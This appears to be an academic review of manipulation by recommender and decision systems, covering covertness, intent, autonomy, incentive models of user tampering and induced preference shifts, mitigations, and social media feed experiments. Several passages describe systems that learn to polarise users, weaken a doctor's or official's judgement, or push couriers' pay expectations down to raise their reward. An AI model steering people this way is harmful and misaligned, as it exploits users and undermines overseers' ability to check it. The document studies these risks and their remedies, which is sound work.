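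Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. This doesn't fit the marketing expert. She never agreed to the advertisements, but she isn't coerced either, because nobody has reduced her acceptable options to one. So open manipulation seems possible.

Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, it disappears whenever the target sees through it. Victims would then seem to have a duty to see through it, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. This argument is weaker, because deception also fails when its target sees through it, and that doesn't imply that fraud victims are to blame or that fraud should be legal.

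Klenk's account handles the examples best, but it is very broad. He accepts that it covers much ordinary selling, and parents who get small children to do things without explaining why, and he says that manipulation in his sense isn't always wrong. The narrower idea of covert steering is more useful for human control. The marketing expert can discount the advertisements, block them or complain, but someone who doesn't know that a system is influencing her has no reason to do any of this, or to stop the system if she oversees it.

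### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes.

| Axis | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the person increase the system's reward in training? | A system may never act on an incentive |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning the effect? | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
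| Covertness | How far is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change her? | Asking her may suggest the answer |
| Harm | Would she have been better off without the system's action? | Somebody has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and what "better off" means |

They test for an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. For the video feed, one such path is

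$$\text{clip shown} \;\rightarrow\; \text{user's tastes} \;\rightarrow\; \text{later watching time}$$

The path shows that changing her tastes could help the feed achieve its objective. The feed may still not change them, either because it has too little data or training or because its influence on her is too weak.

How much harm a system has done depends on the comparison used. Suppose a woman read the news for 60 minutes a day before she installed the video app and now reads it for 10. Compared with her earlier habits, she reads 50 minutes less. But if her interest would have faded to 20 minutes without the app, the app accounts for only 10 minutes of the drop. The answer also depends on whether "without the app" means a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. Carroll and colleagues warn that such choices can involve hidden value judgements.

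Intent seems to require a mind, but Carroll and colleagues define it without one. A system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They add that this doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a basic test with four conditions:

1. The system could have acted differently.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
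3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

The video feed intends, in a thin sense, for the user to keep watching, because it could have shown another clip, it records how long she watches, it predicts that this clip will hold her attention, and longer watching raises its reward. But if it predicts only one clip ahead, it doesn't predict that her tastes will change, so it doesn't intend the change even if it causes it. A feed that plans over months and models how her tastes respond could also intend to change them.

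Researchers can also test for intent. Suppose the charity's chatbot tells a donor sad stories, and researchers have her stop responding to the stories. If the chatbot switches to flattery, that is evidence that it was pursuing the donation and not merely repeating stories from its training data.

Klenk thinks most machines can't aim to reveal reasons to people because they don't grasp what a reason is, so they may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. But his definition also requires a manipulator to aim at an effect, and a machine too simple to aim at revealing reasons may be too simple to aim at anything. Klenk was writing in 2021, and language models now state reasons fluently, though people dispute whether the models grasp them.

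*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could impute intention from the designers, the product or the user, or ask instead whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. Foreseeability suits learned behaviour better, because developers often don't intend what their systems learn. A company that has evidence that its feed changes what users want, and leaves the feed as it is, can't plausibly call the effect an accident.

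Covert steering doesn't have to be intentional, but its definition must exclude influences such as the weather, which can affect someone's mood without her noticing. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* does this by excluding accidental influence. Unlike the weather, a trained feed adjusts to how people respond, because training keeps whatever got similar people to respond in the past. This adjustment is enough to make the feed's influence non-accidental, even if nobody planned it.

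### Wanting to want something

Covert steering threatens personal autonomy, a person's capacity to direct her life by reasons and values she accepts as her own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained a closely related idea by distinguishing two levels of desire. A first-order desire is for something, such as a cigarette, while a second-order desire is about another desire, such as wishing not to want the cigarette. An addict who hates his addiction but smokes anyway is acting on a desire he doesn't want to be moved by. Frankfurt describes him as a passive bystander to the forces that move him.

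The philosopher Gerald Dworkin also saw autonomy as people's capacity to reflect on their desires and to accept or change them, but he added that this reflection must be independent. Without this condition, a person would count as directing her own life even if a system had made her want to watch videos all evening and then made her approve of wanting it. It is hard to say exactly when reflection is independent, though, since everyone's values come partly from other people.

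*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's distinction to social media feeds. Suppose a user stops at a video for twelve seconds. She may like such videos and want more of them. She may have found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or hate it and be unable to look away. Perhaps she wasn't watching at all, because her husband had started talking to her. The feed records twelve seconds in every case. If it learns mainly from behaviour, it can't distinguish the wants she endorses from those she would rather not have, and it will serve both.

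Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who offered people limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although participants had no incentive to set limits, 78% set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people, then, do wish they wanted to use their phones less, but that doesn't mean the apps created the desires they were resisting.

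Serving only the wants that people endorse has a drawback, because people don't always know what those wants are. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women. Brown thinks feeds can help people understand themselves in this way, and that following only their explicit requests might prevent it. He suggests that software could instead show a user which group's tastes hers resemble, then let her decide what to make of the resemblance and whether she wants more of the same.

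### Hypernudges

An ordinary nudge is the same for everyone. When a canteen puts salad at the front, every customer can see it there. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises and keeps updating from data about each person. A food delivery app might detect that one customer orders dessert when he has worked late, show him a picture of a cake at that hour, and change the picture if he doesn't respond.

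Matching the nudge to the person can make it much stronger. Suppose an app has three appeals, each of which works on 30% of the customers it suits and 3% of the others, and each suits a third of the customers. If it shows everyone the same appeal, the share it moves is

$$\frac{30\% + 3\% + 3\%}{3} = 12\%$$

If the app gives each customer the appeal that suits them, it persuades 30% of them. These figures are illustrative, and a real app would often guess wrongly. But it can try again the next evening and learns from each failure.

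Hypernudges are also harder to notice. A customer who suspects the canteen of pushing salad can compare notes with a friend, because they both see the same counter. A delivery app's customer can't check this way because his friend sees a different screen. He could also think that the timing was a coincidence and that the craving was his own.

A hypernudge can be welcome. The same app could learn when he tends to skip meals and, at his request, remind him to eat. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn. The software would be useless if it didn't change what students believe, and a student can sensibly ask for it.

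### What consent would require

Someone who agrees to an influence has to know its purpose. A user who reads "We personalise your experience" can't tell whether the feed is designed to inform her or to keep her watching. She also needs a rough idea of how the influence works on her, or she may misread it. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees many posts for conservative Muslims, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and starts avoiding her family. But the feed may be responding only to her neighbourhood. Telling her that "users like you" enjoyed these posts wouldn't help, because she still wouldn't know whether those users behave like her or just live near her.

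Consent also requires a real alternative. If a town's only bus timetable is in an app with an engagement-driven feed, a resident who accepts the feed has barely consented to it. The operator could let her see the timetable without the feed. On a social network, a real alternative might be a chronological feed or one that an independent organisation curates. Brown discusses a proposal by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama for a market in independent curation services.

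She must also be able to withdraw. At a minimum, leaving should be as easy as joining, unlike subscriptions that take one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. But some effects outlast the influence. In the X experiment, people who left the algorithmic feed kept following accounts it had led them to. A company could help by listing the accounts a user began to follow under its recommendations and offering to unfollow them. It can't undo a change in her beliefs this way, so it should tell her about that risk before she agrees.

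The timing of consent matters for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The advance answer is better evidence of consent, because the feed may have helped to produce the later approval. But many users ignore the controls platforms already give them, so most people will keep the default, and keeping a default they never notice isn't consent, even if they could have changed it.

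One might object that nobody can need consent to influence people, because influence is unavoidable. Every choice has a setting, and every setting influences people. A canteen has to put some dish at the front, and a feed has to put some post at the top.

A feed has to show items in some order, and any order will influence the user. That doesn't entitle its designers to base the order on what has held this particular user's attention when she was tired, because they can choose another way to order the items. A chronological feed influences her too, but nobody selected that order for its effect on her.

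The objection does show that consent can't mean a signed form for every shelf and menu. The canteen can leave the salad in plain view without asking anyone. The employer should explain the pension default and make it easy to opt out. The video app should ask before it uses what it has learned about a user's weak moments, because she wouldn't expect that use and may be unable to detect it.

When a person oversees an AI system on behalf of others, her consent to its influence may not be enough. A doctor might agree to let diagnostic software phrase its advice in whatever way makes her most likely to accept it, since that would make her day easier. But her patients rely on her to notice when the software is wrong, and they haven't agreed to let it weaken that check.

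## How recommender and decision systems come to steer people

Diagnostic software can weaken a doctor's judgement even if nobody designed it to. If its developers train it to increase how often doctors accept its advice, it can do so by giving better advice or by making doctors easier to convince. The acceptance rate doesn't show which has happened. Similarly, a recommender system can get more clicks by matching its users' preferences or by changing them.

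### The feedback loop

Suppose a woman who mostly watches cooking videos opens a video app. The app then goes through a cycle:

1. The software predicts how likely she is to click on each available video, using records of what she and similar people have done.
2. It ranks the videos by that prediction.
3. It shows her the top few.
4. It records what she clicks and how long she watches.
5. The developers retrain the software on the new records, which changes the next predictions.

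What she wants affects the records in step 4, but what she sees in step 3 can change what she wants. A clip about a feud between two celebrities may bore her on Monday and interest her on Friday, once she knows who they are. The software has her clicks from both days, but no record of what she would have wanted on Friday if it had never shown her the feud.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated this loop using Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening records. The simulated users follow a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves, and the software retrains on their choices at regular intervals. With every recommender tested, each user's choices became less varied over time. The same group's earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had found that the loop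 broadened what individuals bought. The newer paper explains that choices can seem to broaden when researchers compare users who follow recommendations more or less often at the end of a simulation, instead of tracking the same users through it.

This is weaker evidence against recommenders than it may seem, because how often users followed recommendations had little effect on the later decline in variety. It mainly affected how varied their choices were at the start. The decline may therefore come partly from the simulated users themselves, who draw 40% of their own options from things they have chosen before.

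### Preferences that the system can change

Researchers usually model a system that acts repeatedly as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The standard version has one fixed rule for the reward, so it can't represent a user who changes her mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a second part to the state, $\theta$, which stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can affect both parts:

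$$\Pr(s_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, \theta_t,\, a_t)$$

The reward also depends on $\theta$, so the same clip can be worth little to her today and a lot next week. A recommender that counts clicks as they arrive, and looks $H$ rounds ahead, maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is called the horizon. Each round counts according to the preferences she has in that round, even if the system changed them.

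A toy case shows when a recommender gets more clicks by changing a user's taste. Item A is a cooking video, which she clicks with probability 0.5 in every round. Item B is a clip about a feud, which she clicks with probability 0.3 in the first three rounds and 0.8 after that, because her taste has shifted. Over $H$ rounds, where $H \geq 3$, A gets $0.5H$ clicks on average and B gets $0.9 + 0.8(H-3)$.

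| Rounds counted | Clicks from A | Clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

B wins only beyond five rounds. It loses 0.2 clicks a round while her taste is shifting, or 0.6 in total, and then gains 0.3 a round, so it needs two more rounds to catch up. More generally, if it takes $k$ rounds to change someone, at a cost of $c$ a round, and the change then brings in an extra $g$ a round, steering pays when

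$$H > k\left(1 + \frac{c}{g}\right)$$

If a change in a person's preferences lasts, steering them is worthwhile for a system that optimizes over a long enough horizon, however much reward it gives up to do so. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for a person whose preferences can change once and can't change back.

Many systems have no fixed last round and give each round $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. B's weighted average is then $0.3 + 0.5\gamma^3$, which exceeds A's 0.5 when $\gamma$ is above about 0.74.

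The software can find this strategy without any concept of taste, using only records in which a rise in clicks follows several feud clips.

### Systems that look only one step ahead

Short-sighted recommenders can change people even if they don't plan to. Deployed systems arguably predict mostly the next click or the next few minutes. A system that counts only the immediate result will always show the video that does best now, which is a good reason to doubt that every feed plans to change its users.

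The simplest example is clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead keeps showing it because the loss comes after that step. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can remove the clickbait, but it also rewards slower kinds of steering.

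A company may also optimize for longer-term results than its software does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that can improve their results by changing the data they receive, and call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning method doesn't act on it. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by one point. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always gave that result.

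The researchers then trained many copies at once, regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each copy learned only from its immediate reward. Even without this selection, one standard short-sighted algorithm cooperated persistently in three runs out of five, because it attributed the benefit of its previous choice to its current one.

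Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which reading about a topic increases a user's interest in it and dissatisfied users leave. Tuning the system by selecting among copies of it made its predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers built those changes into the simulation, so it shows only that a tuning method can speed them up.

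Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the most successful. Suppose neither of two versions plans ahead, but one happens to favour feud clips. After ten rounds, that version has received 6.5 clicks per user and the other 5, so the company keeps it, perhaps without knowing that it changes users. How often this happens depends on how long the tests last and what the company measures.

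Some systems do count later rewards. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) cites Facebook's use of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training software to maximise reward over many steps. But the Facebook and YouTube examples date from 2018 to 2020 and don't establish how far ahead today's feeds count rewards. So the objection still applies to a claim that a particular platform plans to change its users, unless someone can show how far ahead that platform's system counts them.

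### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions to increase later engagement. They call tampering learnable if the system can affect the user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. They say a system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

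In the toy case, she would never develop a taste for the feud in that other world, and the system would always show her cooking videos. A system that shows her the feud is therefore exploiting tampering. This test can be applied without settling what software can intend. But outside a simulation, nobody can train the system in the other world and compare.

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran such a simulation with five imaginary users. The software made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can make people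 more polarised.

Trained with Q-learning, the software developed a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent about the first quarter of the session learning his preferences. It then showed him mostly right-wing articles, which he seldom clicked but which pushed him further left. In the second half it showed him left-wing articles, which he now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used similar strategies on users who hadn't been in its training. The centrist's preferences didn't respond to the recommendations, so the software showed him centrist articles.

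The strategy got only about as many clicks as a much simpler rule, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy when a milder one would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a company could give up such a strategy and lose few clicks. The simple rule wasn't entirely harmless, though, since random recommendations include some from the opposing side.

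The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation themselves. Their result is good evidence that a standard algorithm can discover and use such an effect without being told to, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real readers, which takes field experiments to measure.

### Estimating the shift before release

An induced preference shift is a change that a system's choices cause in what a person wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate these shifts before they release a new recommender. The company first trains a model on past sessions to infer what users wanted at each moment and how those wants changed. It then runs the new recommender on this model instead of on real users. Finally, it compares the preferences the model predicts with preferences the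 company considers relatively safe.

They use two such comparisons. One is the user's initial preferences, written $u_0$. The other, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, is the preferences she would have developed by time $t$ if she had received random recommendations, which is their approximation to having no recommender. The company can also train the recommender to score well by all three standards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

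Here $\hat r_t(u)$ is how engaging the item she chose at time $t$ would be to someone with preferences $u$, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the weight of the two added terms. An item gets the full score only if it would also appeal to her under her earlier preferences and under those she might otherwise have developed, so the added terms act as a penalty on shifting her tastes.

The table gives total scores over ten rounds, averaged across 1,000 simulated sessions.

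| Preferences used to judge the items | One step ahead, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by shifting users towards a narrow range of tastes and then serving them items they would originally have found worthless. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction but less far, which is further evidence that a short horizon alone doesn't prevent a system from changing preferences.

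The penalty cut the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it might be significant to a company that depends on advertising revenue. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on the model of users, as a real company would have to, instead of on the simulated users themselves.

However, the simulation was chosen so that a long-horizon system would have something to gain by shifting users' tastes. The simulated users tend to adopt preferences that are easy to satisfy, an idea from economics, and real people may change in more complicated ways. A company can't observe preferences directly, so it must make assumptions about how they lead to clicks. A random feed is an odd stand-in for having no recommender, since it would influence people too.

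### Which preferences to respect

A company might promise to respect its users' preferences, but that promise is ambiguous when preferences change. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food, so the assistant can't respect both preferences.

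In the toy case, the answer depends on whose judgement counts. The next table shows click probabilities summed over ten rounds, using each probability as a rough measure of how much she wants the item.

| Preferences that count | Always A | Always B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 | 3 | A |
| Current, round by round | 5 | 6.5 | B |
| Final | 5 | 8 | B |
| Counterfactual, if her taste wouldn't have changed without the app | 5 | 3 | A |

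Judging the system by the user's final preferences gives it the most freedom. This standard favours B after only three rounds, because the changed user approves in hindsight even of the clips that bored her at the time. Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training chat models on people's approval resembles using this standard.

Serving a person's initial preferences can hold her to wants she has outgrown for good reasons, although it seems the safer choice. It may even change her for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

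The counterfactual standard depends on what would have happened without the system. If her friends would have got her interested in the feud after three rounds anyway, the best plan is to show three cooking videos and then seven feud clips, worth 7.1. But nobody can observe what would have happened. Under this standard, a tutor also gets no credit for getting a student interested in algebra if the student would never have become interested alone.

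We can't choose between these standards by mathematics alone. The numbers for B could describe a taste for string quartets or for celebrity feuds, and many people would welcome the first change and regret the second. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals accepts a system only if every version of the person it could produce would be at least as well off, by that version's standards, as with no system. This fails for Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories but would always want them if he came to believe them, because only a system that does nothing satisfies both versions of him.

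Informed agreement can settle some cases that the formulas can't. For example, if the woman asks the app to help her learn to like string quartets, her request covers the three dull evenings.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can shorten the horizon, which removes the reward for plans that take a long time to pay off, including useful ones such as a language course with a tedious first month. They must also make sure that their tuning doesn't bring the longer horizon back. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating copies of the software through different groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated news service.

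Another remedy keeps the long horizon but ignores any reward that comes from changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to harm it deliberately. Preferences are their main example. They score each action $a$ by the reward it would bring if the person's preferences $Z$ developed as they would under some default action $\bar a$:

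$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

Suppose the default is to show cooking videos. In the calculation, the user then never develops a taste for the feud, so each feud clip counts as 0.3 clicks, regardless of how often she would really click. Over ten rounds, A scores 5 and B scores 3, and A scores higher over any number of rounds.

This removes the system's incentive to change her preferences, but the system can still change them as a side effect. Months of cooking videos might make her lose interest in the news, and the score would not reflect that. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require preferences to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might qualify, because most people can think critically when exposed to many competing influences. That is less plausible for someone who gets most of her news from one feed.

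The calculation is also difficult. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effects it requires, so developers have to rely on assumptions about how preferences change. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a model based on old preferences would serve users badly. For example, someone who became interested in politics on her own would still see very little of it.

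Developers could instead allow some influence but limit the total. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that they govern how people's preferences develop over time, partly to keep that development "bounded against manipulation". The strictest limit would allow no influence on preferences. Carroll and colleagues considered a system that may maximise clicks only if preferences develop exactly as they would have without it, and in most of their examples the system could do nothing. A looser limit would allow useful influence, but also some harmful influence of the same size.

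A weekly limit on how far a feed may shift a user's preferences isn't enough, because small changes add up. If a feed may shift the share of time a user wants to spend on news by one percentage point a week, it could shift it by 52 points in a year. Separate limits for each app have the same weakness, because if she uses five apps, their effects can also add up.

Enforcing a limit on how much a feed influences people requires measuring that influence. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. Two auditors using different methods could therefore disagree about whether the same feed had exceeded its limit. The paper also separates passing wants from goals, identity and values. A regulator could use that distinction to set a generous limit for influence on tastes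 in videos and a strict one for influence on political values.

Users can limit a recommender's influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models someone who becomes less likely to click whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it started. In theory and in simulation, this reduces the drift in her opinion. But if the recommendations and her friends' opinions remain far from her starting point, her clicking falls towards zero, so she also loses the benefits of the service. Her friends may also pass on to her what the service has shown them. The strategy works only if she notices that her opinion has moved.

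### Offers to platform workers

The same incentive can arise in a decision system that sets pay. Suppose a delivery company charges customers £10 per delivery, and its software decides what to offer each courier for the job. The software's reward is whatever the company keeps. One courier accepts 90% of offers at £7, which earns the company an average of £2.70 per offer. She accepts only 40% at £5, which earns it £2.00. But after 20 low offers, she starts to regard £5 as normal and accepts 80%, which earns it £4.00.

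By the formula for the toy case, low offers pay when the software counts more than

$$20\left(1 + \frac{0.70}{1.30}\right) \approx 30.8$$

offers. Software that looks ahead 31 offers or more will therefore push her idea of fair pay down. Software that counts only the current offer won't, but a company that tests pay schemes for a month and keeps the most profitable one may get the same result. The figures are invented, and show how the incentive could arise, not that any company acts on it.

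The record of what she accepts is also ambiguous. She may take £5 because she now thinks it is fair, or because she has used up her savings and the rent is due. Her preferences have changed only in the first case, although the second may harm her more.

The company could adopt a path-specific objective and count every £5 offer at her original acceptance rate, which would make £7 the better offer over any time horizon. Publishing a rate for each type of job would be simpler, and would stop the software from varying pay according to how each courier responds. Unlike a recommender, which has to choose something for each user, a company can set pay without predicting what each person will put up with. The company would lose some flexibility, for instance if it needed more couriers on a wet evening and its published rates didn't allow for that.

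Software that advises an official can shift her standards if it is rewarded when she agrees. For example, a fraud-detection tool might flag only blatant cases at first, then gradually add weaker ones. The official may keep agreeing as her idea of a suspicious claim changes. Developers can remove this incentive by rewarding the tool when an independent check confirms its advice, whether or not she accepted it. These checks take time and money.

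Outcomes can also mislead developers, because they depend on what people did with earlier advice. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that rated asthma patients as being at lower risk from pneumonia. These patients had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors then treated them less aggressively because of the low scores, they would remove the care that had made the scores low. To predict the risk correctly, developers would need to know how these patients fare without that care, which the hospital's records don't show.

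## What feeds and rankings measurably do to people

The most reliable way to find out how a feed affects what people think is to give similar people different feeds and compare them afterwards. A platform's records don't show what a user would now think if she had spent the past year with a different feed.

### What a feed experiment can show

Platforms control both the ranking and most of the data about it. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a New York University research centre, notes that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Some researchers now work around this with a browser extension that rearranges posts after the platform sends them but before the user sees them. The method works on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones.

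In a randomised experiment, researchers assign feeds to participants at random, so the groups should be alike on average in every other way. If the groups later differ by more than coincidence would explain, the feed is the likely cause. Researchers usually report these differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

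The smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect depends on the number of participants, $N$. With two equal groups it is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{5.6}{\sqrt{N}}$$

standard deviations, which is 0.18 for 1,000 people and 0.04 for 23,000. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers can lower it further. "No significant effect" therefore means that any effect is probably small, not that there is none.

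Even very large experiments miss some of the effects a feed may have. An average shift of two points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved two points, or that one person in twenty moved 40. Changing one user's feed leaves her friends' feeds as they were and gives politicians and journalists no reason to post differently, but people might write different things if a platform changed everyone's feed. Most experiments also end within a few months, so they can't detect effects that take years to build up.

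### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual algorithmic feeds with chronological ones over three months, with more than 20,000 users on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But there was no significant change in their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one).

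*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a second experiment, in which 23,377 Facebook users were shown about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. They saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. A third experiment removed reshared posts, which lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations and left their attitudes about the same.

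These experiments could detect effects on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 SD. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 SD a year, so a feed could have added a year's worth of polarisation without the researchers detecting it. The results rule out large, fast effects from these particular changes, but not slow ones that accumulate.

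Social media is unlikely to be the main cause of rising polarisation in the United States. Polarisation there had been rising for about two decades before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to be online. Many other countries with the same platforms have seen no comparable rise.

### What people click on and what they say they want

A feed can serve people badly without changing their politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 study of 806 users of Twitter (now X). The researchers collected the first ten posts the platform's algorithm had chosen for each user and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

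| Measure | Algorithm's posts compared with the newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger the post expresses | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| How the user feels about her own opponents afterwards | −0.17 SD |
| Whether she wants such posts, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Whether she wants such posts, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own tests had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet when users reported their feelings right after reading each post, they hardly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the posts they would have seen without it. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge, but these immediate reactions don't show lasting harm.

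Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by whether the user said they wanted such posts. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So a feed that gives people what they ask for may also shield them from disagreement. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by ranking the less hostile ones higher, they removed much of the hostile content without this side effect. A platform could probably do better, since it has far more than 20 posts to choose from.

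People also reject some of their own wants when they think about how they spend their time. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, participants used their phones less when they could set themselves binding limits. The economists also paid some participants to use social media less for a while. Those participants' use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is partly a habit. The economists fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

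By this estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend 31 of them in a way she wouldn't have chosen in advance. The figure depends on the model, and it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from other effects, such as that of having a phone within reach. But if developers train a feed on viewing time, those 31 minutes count as much as the other 69.

### Experiments on X, Reddit and YouTube

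The Meta experiments mostly changed which sources people saw or the order in which posts appeared. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) targeted hostile posts directly. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. The extension counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. For one week, it moved hostile posts far down some users' feeds and added hostile posts to others'.

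Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals are wide. The first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The two experiments produced effects of similar size in opposite directions, which makes a coincidence less likely. Users also reported less anger while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

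Piccardi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, and 74% said they had noticed nothing. The 74% includes people in the control groups, who had no change to notice, and all the participants had agreed to take part. Still, the result suggests that a platform could make such a change without most users realising it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Its 9,386 participants used a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added posts from credible news organisations. Together the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards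 the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own.

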